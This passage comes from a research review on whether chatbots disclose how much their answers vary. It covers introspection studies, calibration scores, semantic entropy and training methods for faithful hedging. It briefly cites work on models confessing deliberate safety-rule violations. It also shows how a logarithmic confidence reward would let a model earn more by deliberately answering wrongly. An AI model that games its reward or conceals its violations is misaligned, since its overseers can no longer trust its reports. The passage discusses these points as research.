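Introspection tests address this more directly, usually by checking whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can with the same information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two studies with differing results. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and found signs that the models had access to information that the behavior alone didn't provide. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

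*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) comes closest to testing models on their answer distributions. The researchers gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and averaged each model's preferences over ten runs with written reasoning. They then asked the model to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

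Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that models have hidden access to their later decisions, but a simpler explanation is that the model just answers the dilemma again. It would tend to agree with itself because it has the same leanings both times, and the request for a prediction may make it consider the dilemma more broadly. The study's analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this explanation. Under the prediction prompt, the model drew on a wider spread of words in the question, which the researchers suggest leads to a more careful analysis. For disclosure, the mechanism would matter little if the predictions were accurate. But SelfReflect tested models on ordinary factual questions, and they described themselves poorly.

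Models do seem to have some access to their own predictions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged whether they had intended certain words in their reply or the words had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 appeared to do this using their earlier predictions of what would come next. A model needs this kind of information to hedge faithfully. But the study also suggests that models may use entirely different mechanisms for different kinds of self-report, so a model that succeeds at this task may not be able to describe the range of answers it could give.

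Joglekar and colleagues, cited by Yona and colleagues (2026), provide evidence on the other side. They trained models to admit misconduct after the fact in "confessions." The models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but this did not extend to factual errors. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent. That explanation fits errors the model repeats every time better than cases where it gives three different birthdays for the same person, since the conflict is then in its probabilities even if it doesn't represent which date is right. A better test for undisclosed variation would ask models to confess that they might have answered differently.

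Overall, the introspection tests give little support to the claim that chatbots deliberately hide their uncertainty, because models' reports of how much their answers vary are usually wrong.

### Is faithfulness achievable?

Yona and colleagues (2026) are nevertheless optimistic because, as they argued in 2024, faithfulness requires only information about the model. If the model's confidence in an answer is 0.6, it has to detect that and choose words to match.

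This argument is strongest when applied to training. A developer can sample 20 answers, count the contradictions and work out the correct hedge without consulting an expert. Fine-tuning experiments based on this approach have had some success. But training also changes the model's answers, so a hedge that was correct at the start can become wrong, a problem Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox. Developers therefore need to draw fresh samples as training proceeds, which takes a lot of computation but is conceptually simple.

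The claim that the model only has to "detect" its confidence is weaker, because the software has only the next token's probabilities at each step, not the full distribution of answers they lead to. For a one-word answer, the two are nearly the same. For a longer answer, the probability of a meaning is a sum over all the ways of wording it. For a reasoning model, it is also a sum over all the reasoning that could have come before the answer.

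Suppose a reasoning model produces the 60, 30 and 10 percent split in Question 1, and each run settles firmly on one answer before the reply begins. Once a run has reached B, the probability of writing "B" is close to 1. The runs diverged early in the working, and by the end there may be little trace of the alternatives. If the model reported its confidence at that moment, it would express almost no doubt, even though 70 percent of runs would give a different answer. To reflect that variation, the model would have to learn to estimate from the question alone how often its working leads to each answer. The results on ethical dilemmas suggest this may be partly possible, but the estimate would be a prediction about the model's own behavior and could be wrong.

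A chatbot can sample several answers and summarize them instead of relying on such predictions. In the SelfReflect experiments, a plain answer took an average of 1.6 seconds, while generating and summarizing 20 samples took 4.5 seconds and produced a response about twice as long. A company could therefore have its chatbot report the split in Question 1 without making the model better at introspection, if the company was willing to pay for the extra computation and its users were willing to wait.

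## Tests against correct answers, and what they miss when every sample agrees

Sampling several answers and summarizing them would show a user how much a chatbot's answers vary, but not whether its usual answer is true. To check that, researchers compare the model's confidence with an answer key. The confidence may be a figure in the model's reply, the probability it assigns to its own words, or the share of its samples that agree.

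### Three scores for confidence

Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, often ten bands of equal width, and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of all answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

Here Σ adds up the bands, and 0 means perfect calibration. The Brier score needs no bands. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

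Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. The confidence reward that Puri and colleagues describe subtracts the same squared gap.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The score is 0.5 on average if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

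Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Confidence in the ten answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five answers (four correct) and 0.4 for the other five (two correct) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 for the same two groups | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

In the second row, six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and lower confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

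A constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The third row ranks the answers in the same order as the second, so its AUROC is the same, but its confidence is far too high. Poor calibration and poor separation both worsen the Brier score, so the score can't show which problem a model has.

Overconfidence like that in the third row is fairly easy to fix without retraining, by relabeling 0.95 as 0.8 and 0.85 as 0.4. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used this kind of correction to cut the calibration error of one confidence signal from 0.182 to 0.021, but the signal still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Relabeling can't improve the constant confidence of 0.6 because it contains no information about which answers are wrong.

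### What weak discrimination costs

An AUROC of 0.71 is realistic. Yona and colleagues (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that most AUROCs fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In one study, the average was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Newer reasoning models are in the same range. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three multiple-choice tests, and their stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.745.

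The simulated model had an AUROC of 0.71 and had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25 to 5 percent. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28 percent. That share falls below 5 percent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which Yona and colleagues say no reported method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge.

The 5 percent is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. After the cut, the simulated model answers about 36 percent of questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, so about one in eight of its answers is still wrong. With the distributions the paper used, making 95 percent of the given answers correct would mean withholding even more correct answers, about 97 percent of them.

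The data are artificial, though, with 25,000 confidence scores drawn from curves chosen to resemble a real model's. Two models with the same AUROC can have different costs, because the cost depends on how many wrong answers have very high confidence.

### What post-training does to calibration

In the best-known example, GPT-4 (2023), the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-training made it less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even while it improves accuracy. The paper attributes the harm to developers generally not measuring calibration.

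Confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the model's probability for the letter A is its confidence in answer A. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70 percent. If a model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right 70 percent of the time on questions where its confidence is 70 percent.

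In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia, both small and large base models were nearly always well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why this kind of calibration arises even though pretraining doesn't explicitly reward it. Suppose a model puts 70 percent on its top answer to many questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. It would predict text better if it lowered the probability of its top answer whenever that probability was 70 percent. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, but only if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. The other steps of the explanation rest on weaker theorems and experiments.

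One experiment trained a small add-on to predict a model's answer distribution from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easy to predict were also well calibrated. So for short answers, base models seem to contain usable information about their range of answers, although the post-trained models in the SelfReflect tests could not describe theirs.

Models were less well calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. On school problems, a base model's most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but many runs reached a different answer, so the model was underconfident. This fits the argument that a reasoning model cannot easily predict what answer its reasoning will reach.

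Stages of post-training differ in how they affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base model and the version trained to imitate examples were better calibrated than the version that had also undergone direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that further training on examples restored calibration in a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning.

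Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also worsen calibration, as the theory of 0-or-1 rewards predicts. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from a mathematics competition. But the error was already large before this training.

The conversation format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the problem to post-trained models being more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

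### Figures for newer chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. For commercial models, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard published calibration errors on 2,500 very hard academic questions. Each model stated its confidence in its answer. In August 2025 the errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. The most accurate model got 25 percent of the questions right and had an error of 50 points.

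These figures probably overstate how overconfident the models were in ordinary use. The exam accepted only questions that several leading models had answered wrong or, if multiple-choice, had answered no better than chance. Even a model that is right nine times in ten when it is 90 percent sure will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The figures are also old. By September 2026, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page was introducing a revised set of questions for when leading models reach the highest score that the original's faulty questions allow.

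Two tests from late 2026 are relevant to the problem, though neither measures a chatbot's calibration. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, in which Google DeepMind measured the share of easy questions that models answer correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent, so it gave at least one wrong answer to about one easy question in 13. Unless the model's wording changed on those questions, it did not disclose this variation.

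Artificial Analysis (2026) included calibrated confidence in the main score of its Decision Index. A right answer earns more than 50 points out of 100 and a wrong one earns less, with the exact score depending on the model's confidence. The index covers specialized "decision models" rather than chatbots, and the leaders' score of 73 combines accuracy and calibration. One of its tests rewords 120 questions, for example by reordering the options or negating a yes-or-no question, and checks whether the model's probabilities stay the same. This can expose inconsistency, such as the bias toward existing policies, that repeating the identical question would miss.

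### Semantic entropy

All of these scores need an answer key, which a user asking a real question doesn't have. Semantic entropy is a way to estimate from the model's answers alone whether it is guessing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. The software samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. This is the logarithm of the diversity score that Wright and colleagues took from ecology.

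If ten answers to Question 1 split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to 0.90 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). With ten samples, the total can range from 0, when all the answers are identical, to 2.30, when they all differ.

High semantic entropy is a useful warning. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, the entropy was 1.10, the highest possible for three samples. Low entropy is less informative, since a model may repeat an answer because it is well established, because the training text contained a popular mistake, or because post-training removed the alternatives.

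### When all ten samples agree

In March 2026 Liu measured how often this problem arises. In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-14B gave ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

When every sample agrees, semantic entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Across such questions, right and wrong answers all get the same score, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. This follows from the definition, and it holds for any other score based only on disagreement between the samples. Drawing more samples helps only if a different answer appears.

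Unanimous answers were rare before post-training. On the first 200 questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave answers that all fell into one group 1.0 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for the post-trained version. In a smaller test with five samples per question, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only lowered the share of unanimous answers from 42 to 38 percent.

Some of this agreement is what a user would want. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a model replied ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body, which is correct. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it sometimes gave the popular "The British are coming!" and sometimes a more historical warning about "the Regulars". Resampling usefully reveals the model's inconsistency about Revere. But if the model repeated a popular misconception ten times, resampling could not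 distinguish it from a correct answer like the one about the seeds.

### How common is it?

The logic is sound, but the 40 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from a single independent researcher, Liu, who tested compressed versions of open models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Liu did not test any commercial chatbots.

The result depends heavily on how the software groups the answers. The 40 percent figure comes from merging answers that share enough two-letter sequences, which measures similarity in spelling rather than meaning. "The seeds are harmful" and "the seeds are not harmful" have an overlap of about 0.8, twice the threshold for merging, so a single group could contain contradictory answers.

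| Method of grouping answers | Questions | Share with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Shared two-letter sequences | 790 | 40% |
| Similar vectors from an embedding model | 790 | 79% |
| Shared two-letter sequences | 200 | 28.5% |
| Answers must imply each other | 200 | 6–9% |

The last method is the standard one for semantic entropy, and it gives by far the lowest figure. Liu objects that it is too strict, because two answers that make the same main point with different supporting details don't imply each other. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish that 40 percent is right.

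Other checks are also less reassuring than the paper suggests. Grouping answers with two embedding models produced a single group on 78 and 92 percent of 50 questions, but the number of groups per question had a correlation of only 0.03 between the two. This probably means that they differ on which questions have only one answer, though Liu treats it as independent confirmation. The letter-based method, also applied to Mistral-7B, produced a single group on 1.0 percent of questions.

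The main experiment also cut answers off after 40 tokens. On a set of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 32 to 8 percent. Part of that fall occurred because longer texts differ more in wording even when they make the same point. Differences in wording also weaken the comparison with the base model, which averaged 9.3 groups in ten answers, since differently worded answers can make the same claim.

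Finally, post-training doesn't have to make a model unanimous, because the effect depends on how developers train it. The share rose from 0 to 4.0 percent during the post-training of Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B, mostly at the DPO stage. For Tulu 3, based on Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 0.5 percent, or one question in 200.

A model whose answers vary can still be overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted high-confidence errors in the same Tulu 3 family. Their rate reached 3.83 percent after the final stage, 13.7 times that of the base model. Both results can hold because Liu compared the spelling of whole answers, while *The Alignment Paradox* used the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens.

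### Looking for a warning elsewhere

When the samples agree, any warning has to come from another source. Liu tried token entropy, which computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for each next token and averages it over the answer. On the questions with a single group, its AUROC was 0.603, better than chance but well below the usual range. Asking the model whether its answer was true did worse than chance over the whole test, with an AUROC of 0.427. The model replied "True" for 89.7 percent of answers, although only 41.9 percent were correct.

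Pandey and colleagues estimated uncertainty from a model's reasoning trace by dividing the number of doubtful phrases, such as "maybe", by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". Combined with the model's stated confidence, this ratio had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy, and used about a tenth of the computation. A quarter of the traces had no doubtful phrases, and 96.1 percent of those led to a correct answer.

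This need not conflict with the finding of Gani and colleagues that hedges in reasoning have little to do with how stable the steps are. A hedge can be a sign that the problem is hard even if it is a poor guide to what the model would write next time. The method also failed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose provider shows only a summary of the reasoning. Only seven of its traces had no doubtful phrase, and three of those seven had wrong answers.

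Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for uncertainty there instead. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found directions in that activity associated with four kinds of doubt: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Their method combined these directions with token entropy and predicted errors better than established methods on three reasoning models and four benchmarks, using one answer per question and no answer key. Pushing a model along these directions made it hesitate even over simple questions, so the directions influence its behavior. A signal of conflicting evidence could in principle reveal a contested question on which the model always gives the same reply, but predicting errors on reasoning benchmarks doesn't test that.

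Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not help it detect errors that it repeats in every sample. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training material, the estimates tracked accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how concentrated the model's answers were. Outside familiar material, repeated errors would therefore tend to get high confidence.

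### A repeated error passes the faithfulness test

The faithfulness score, which compares a model's wording with the consistency of its answers, has the same weakness as semantic entropy. Suppose a model states "A" without hedging in four situations.

| Ten samples | Truth of A | Semantic entropy | Faithfulness of a flat "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 A, 3 B, 1 C | True or false | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 10 A | True | 0 | 1 |
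| 10 A | False | 0 | 1 |
| 10 A | Experts split between A and B | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows get identical scores. Yona and colleagues accept this for false answers, which they call "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. They leave contested claims out of their argument.

Scoring a model against an answer key can show that it is overconfident across a set of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without hedging, gives the same answer to each question every time, and gets 80 right. Its faithfulness is perfect, but its calibration error is 0.2. A developer can see from this error that the model is overconfident, but a user still can't tell which 20 answers are wrong, because all 100 have the same confidence and the AUROC is therefore 0.5.

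Training that makes a model's answers vary less also makes its unhedged statements more faithful, as in the example of 0-or-1 rewards for diagnoses. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing on what share of questions the samples all agree, and how accurate the model is on those questions.

### Questions with no correct answer

Calibration cannot detect the contested case in the last row, because its formula requires each answer to be scored 1 for right or 0 for wrong. "Should the law allow assisted dying?" has no correct answer to score against. If a model says yes with 70 percent confidence, there is no rate of correct answers to compare with that figure. The Brier score and AUROC are undefined here for the same reason.

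Disputes about facts are different because confidence can be well or badly placed. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, for example, is either true or false, so confidence in it has a calibration error in principle. But nobody can calculate the error without knowing whether the interpretation is true.

One way to supply an outcome is to pick an expert at random and count A as correct if that expert holds it. On Question 2, where experts are evenly split, a model that always gave A with full confidence would have a calibration error of 0.5, and one that always gave A with 50 percent confidence would have an error of zero. Under this method, though, confidence means the share of experts who hold A rather than the chance that A is true. The method also requires someone to decide who counts as an expert. A model could avoid the confusion by saying "about half of experts hold A",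 which a survey could show to be right or wrong.

In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, pretraining already makes a substitution of this kind, because the "correct" answer is whatever text followed the question in the training data. Their central theorem holds for any way of grouping answers, including by the side they take. A base model that argues for A in 70 percent of its replies could therefore be well calibrated in the sense that 70 percent of the texts it learned from also argued for A. Their experiments covered only mathematics and trivia, so this remains a prediction. Even if it is right, post-training could change the split.

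## Training and prompting experiments: can models be made to show the range?

If a chatbot doesn't show its range of answers, its developer can change the prompt, retrain the model or edit its replies before users see them. Researchers have tried all three since 2025. Some methods bring out more answers, while others keep the single answer but hedge it more accurately.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

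Zhang and colleagues, who traced narrow answers to raters' preference for familiar text, also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one. With the ready-made prompt, the user asks for five responses, sampled either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10.

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several replies with their probabilities, is based on the idea that a post-trained model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. The typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, but a request for five jokes with probabilities typically gets a varied set. For a story that had to begin "Without a goodbye", the ordinary prompt produced three versions of a woman named Elara vanishing from a bed whose other half was cold. Verbalized sampling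 produced stories featuring a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting, measured as 1 minus average cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues also followed a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model through post-training. The base model's poems scored 45.4 percent for diversity. After preference training, poems from the ordinary prompt scored 10.8 percent and those from verbalized sampling about 30 percent, so much of the range was still available with the right prompt. The standard version of verbalized sampling lowered writing quality, though less in larger models.

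It is less clear that the probabilities are what helps. Human judges rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list accounts for nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the prompts on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.8 percent, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6 percent. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2 percent but raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 92.4 to 93.8 percent. Someone who wants to know what other answers exist may do as well by asking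 for all of them.

### What the stated probabilities describe

A list of answers with percentages looks like a report of the model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues checked the percentages in one case, asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaging ten replies. The averages were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 (zero means the two distributions match exactly). A larger test with 40 questions was based on how often each answer appeared, not on the stated percentages.

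The percentages in the list can match how often names appear in web text without showing how often the model would give each answer. When asked directly for a state, models kept answering California or Texas. If the list gives Wyoming 1 percent, that isn't the chance that the model will say "Wyoming" when asked the ordinary question again, or the chance that Wyoming is a correct answer, which is 100 percent. For a joke, it is hard to say what would make the percentage right or wrong.

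The version that samples from the tails suits fiction but needs particular care elsewhere. Five answers that each have a probability below 0.10 cover less than half of the total probability, and the most likely answer may not be among them. A patient would want to hear the most likely diagnosis, such as appendicitis, first.

### Prompts about self-knowledge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) kept the single answer and tried to improve its wording. A simple instruction to express uncertainty raised faithfulness slightly, and its phrasing made little difference. They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions that described the model as highly aware of its own confidence and gave examples of hedges. The longer instructions raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 over the simple instruction and left accuracy largely unchanged. Human judges preferred the resulting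 answers 83 percent of the time.

To test whether the talk of self-awareness mattered, the researchers removed it and kept the examples of hedges. These are the faithfulness scores on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts. A range means the prompts written by the two models gave different averages.

| Model | Simple instruction | Hedge examples only | Hedge examples and self-awareness |
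|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The self-awareness wording helped every model, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is crucial, but the examples alone produced between half and four-fifths of the gain. The best score in the table, 0.75, is no higher than a model would get by hedging every claim to the same moderate degree, so the averages can't show how much of the improvement came from hedging the answers that needed it and how much from hedging more overall.

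### Training on a model's own disagreements

Fine-tuning can directly teach a model to match its hedges to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which needs no answer key. The researchers drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, without any setting that favors likely words. A smaller model estimated each answer's intrinsic confidence by checking it against the other nine. A table based on studies of how people understand hedging words converted that number into a hedge, and another language model rewrote the answer to include it.

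Applied to ten answers to Question 1, the recipe would produce these training examples.

| Answer | Times given | Agreement with the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5/9, or 0.56 | "likely" |
| B | 3 | 2/9, or 0.22 | "unlikely" |
| C | 1 | 0 | "impossible" |

All ten answers go into the training set with their hedges, so the model learns to keep giving C one time in ten, but with a hedge.

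Preparing the data took 15 hours and each training run about two and a half hours on a single H100 processor. Training raised the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, while instructing it to express uncertainty achieved only 0.58. The gain carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, where the model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Training barely changed which answers the model gave, so the hedges it had learned still matched those answers, which largely avoided the bootstrapping paradox.

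The model's hedges must have followed its confidence to a fair degree, even though its score of 0.78 is only slightly above what a model would score by using the same hedge in every answer. Its hedges ranged from "impossible" in 34 percent of test answers to "certain" in 2 percent. By a rough calculation, assigning the same mix of hedges to the answers at random would score about 0.63.

These answers may not help a reader, however. The model described more than half of its test answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This reply is faithful by the formula, but it only casts doubt on one name and offers no alternative. "Impossible" is also too strong for an answer like C, which the model gives 10 percent of the time. A milder vocabulary, running from "highly improbable" to "definite", scored slightly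 higher, at 0.80, so the method doesn't require the odd phrasing.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the stated confidence together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and give a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

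Under this reward, as calculated earlier, the model scores best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true chance that it is right. In theory, then, reporting confidence honestly does not make the model less accurate.

Not every penalty has this property. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome instead of the square. An answer with an even chance of being right, labeled 50 percent, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would earn more, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and labeling it 0 percent.

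The main experiment used questions that require combining information from two paragraphs in a set. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which often made the right answer uncertain. Training with the ordinary 0-or-1 reward gave an accuracy of 63.0 percent and a calibration error of 0.37. The new reward gave a similar accuracy, 62.1 percent, but a calibration error of only 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the new reward gave slightly better accuracy than the ordinary one and a calibration error of 0.21 instead of 0.46.

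Discrimination improved less. AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.69, still below most of the published results that Yona and colleagues reviewed. The model had learned roughly how often it was wrong and, to a lesser extent, when. The comparison also slightly favors the method, because ordinary training never involves stating confidence. A separate model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers reached a calibration error of 0.07, though it requires running two large models.

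The most relevant result for undisclosed variation is about consistency between runs. Damani and colleagues found that their model less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers. With ordinary training, one user might get "A, 95 percent" for Question 1 and another might get "B, 95 percent".

A right-or-wrong label gives a model the same training signal for a lucky guess as for solid knowledge. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, instead used the spread of the model's own sampled answers. They turned several answers to each question into vectors and used the similarities between them to compute an entropy, which is higher when the answers are more scattered. A curve fitted to questions with known answers converted this entropy into a probability of error. Training then rewarded the model more the closer its stated uncertainty came to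 that probability. The answers were fixed in advance, so this training could not change them.

| Model | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, school mathematics | AUROC, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with written reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Trained on right and wrong answers | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the spread of samples | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

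Neither method's training included mathematics. On mathematics questions, the two trained models separated right answers from wrong ones equally well and differed only in how high their stated confidence was. The experiment covered only one model, with 7 billion parameters, so the very low error on mathematics may be partly due to luck.

This method sets one target per question, whichever answer the model gives. In Question 1, the users who got A, B and C would all see the same level of doubt, even though the model is much less likely to give C again than A or B. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning gives each of these answers a different hedge.

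### Rewarding several answers

Puri and colleagues trained a model to put its alternatives into the reply. The model reasons once and then lists K different answers. Write cᵢ for 1 if answer i is on the list of correct answers and 0 if it isn't, and qᵢ for the confidence attached to it. The basic reward counts the correct answers:

reward = Σ cᵢ

The fuller version subtracts the average squared error of the confidences:

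reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

The medical test came from DDXPlus, a dataset of patient descriptions with several plausible diagnoses for each. For a fair comparison, the researchers sampled the one-answer model three times and had the multi-answer model list three diagnoses.

| Training | Prompt | Correct diagnoses per set of three | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 |
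| One answer | List of three | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Three answers | List of three | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| One answer with confidence | One answer, sampled three times | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| One answer with confidence | List of three | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Three answers with confidence | List of three | 0.77 | 0.43 |

The model trained to give multiple answers found more of the correct diagnoses, but its first answer was right less often. The second row suggests that the training didn't cause this loss, since a model trained on single answers lost just as much first-answer accuracy when the researchers simply asked it for three. In the versions with confidence, asking for a list lowered first-answer accuracy more, and multi-answer training recovered part of the loss. On short programming tasks, by contrast, multi-answer training raised first-answer accuracy from 0.29 to 0.49.

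A model trained to give multiple answers produces the alternatives in one run, while summarizing repeated samples requires several. Generating three diagnoses in one run took 57 percent as many tokens as three separate runs.

This training still favors the most likely answers. In the example where 50 percent of patients have condition A, 30 percent have B and 20 percent have C, a model that names two conditions earns an average basic reward of 0.8 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C. The trained model should therefore always list A and B, and never C. But if it also gives their probabilities, a reader can see that they add up to only 80 percent.

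That depends on accurate percentages, which Puri and colleagues did not always get. On the medical questions, the stated confidences were well calibrated. On the trivia questions with missing paragraphs, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, although the correct answer was among them less than 30 percent of the time. The reward penalizes this overconfidence, but training did not eliminate it. The calibration error of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and its confidence.

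### Choosing the hedge outside the model

The remaining approach edits the model's output without changing the model. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a dictionary that rates how much confidence each hedge conveys. They inserted each hedge into statements that nobody could check and had three small language models judge how confident the results sounded. Each entry records the average judgment and how closely the judgments agreed, because two hedges with the same average can differ in how consistently readers understand them.

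To answer a question, the software samples 20 responses, groups them by meaning and takes one from the largest group. It estimates a confidence, for example from the size of that group, and corrects it using questions with known answers. It then looks up the five hedges closest to that confidence in a dictionary and has a language model rewrite the response with them. Using group size to estimate confidence reduced the wording's calibration error by 45 to 59 percent on average across five open models, on held-out questions from the same datasets. When the researchers skipped the dictionary and gave the rewriting model the target numbers directly, the wording followed the confidence much less closely. This fits Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' finding that many models have trouble turning known uncertainty into words.

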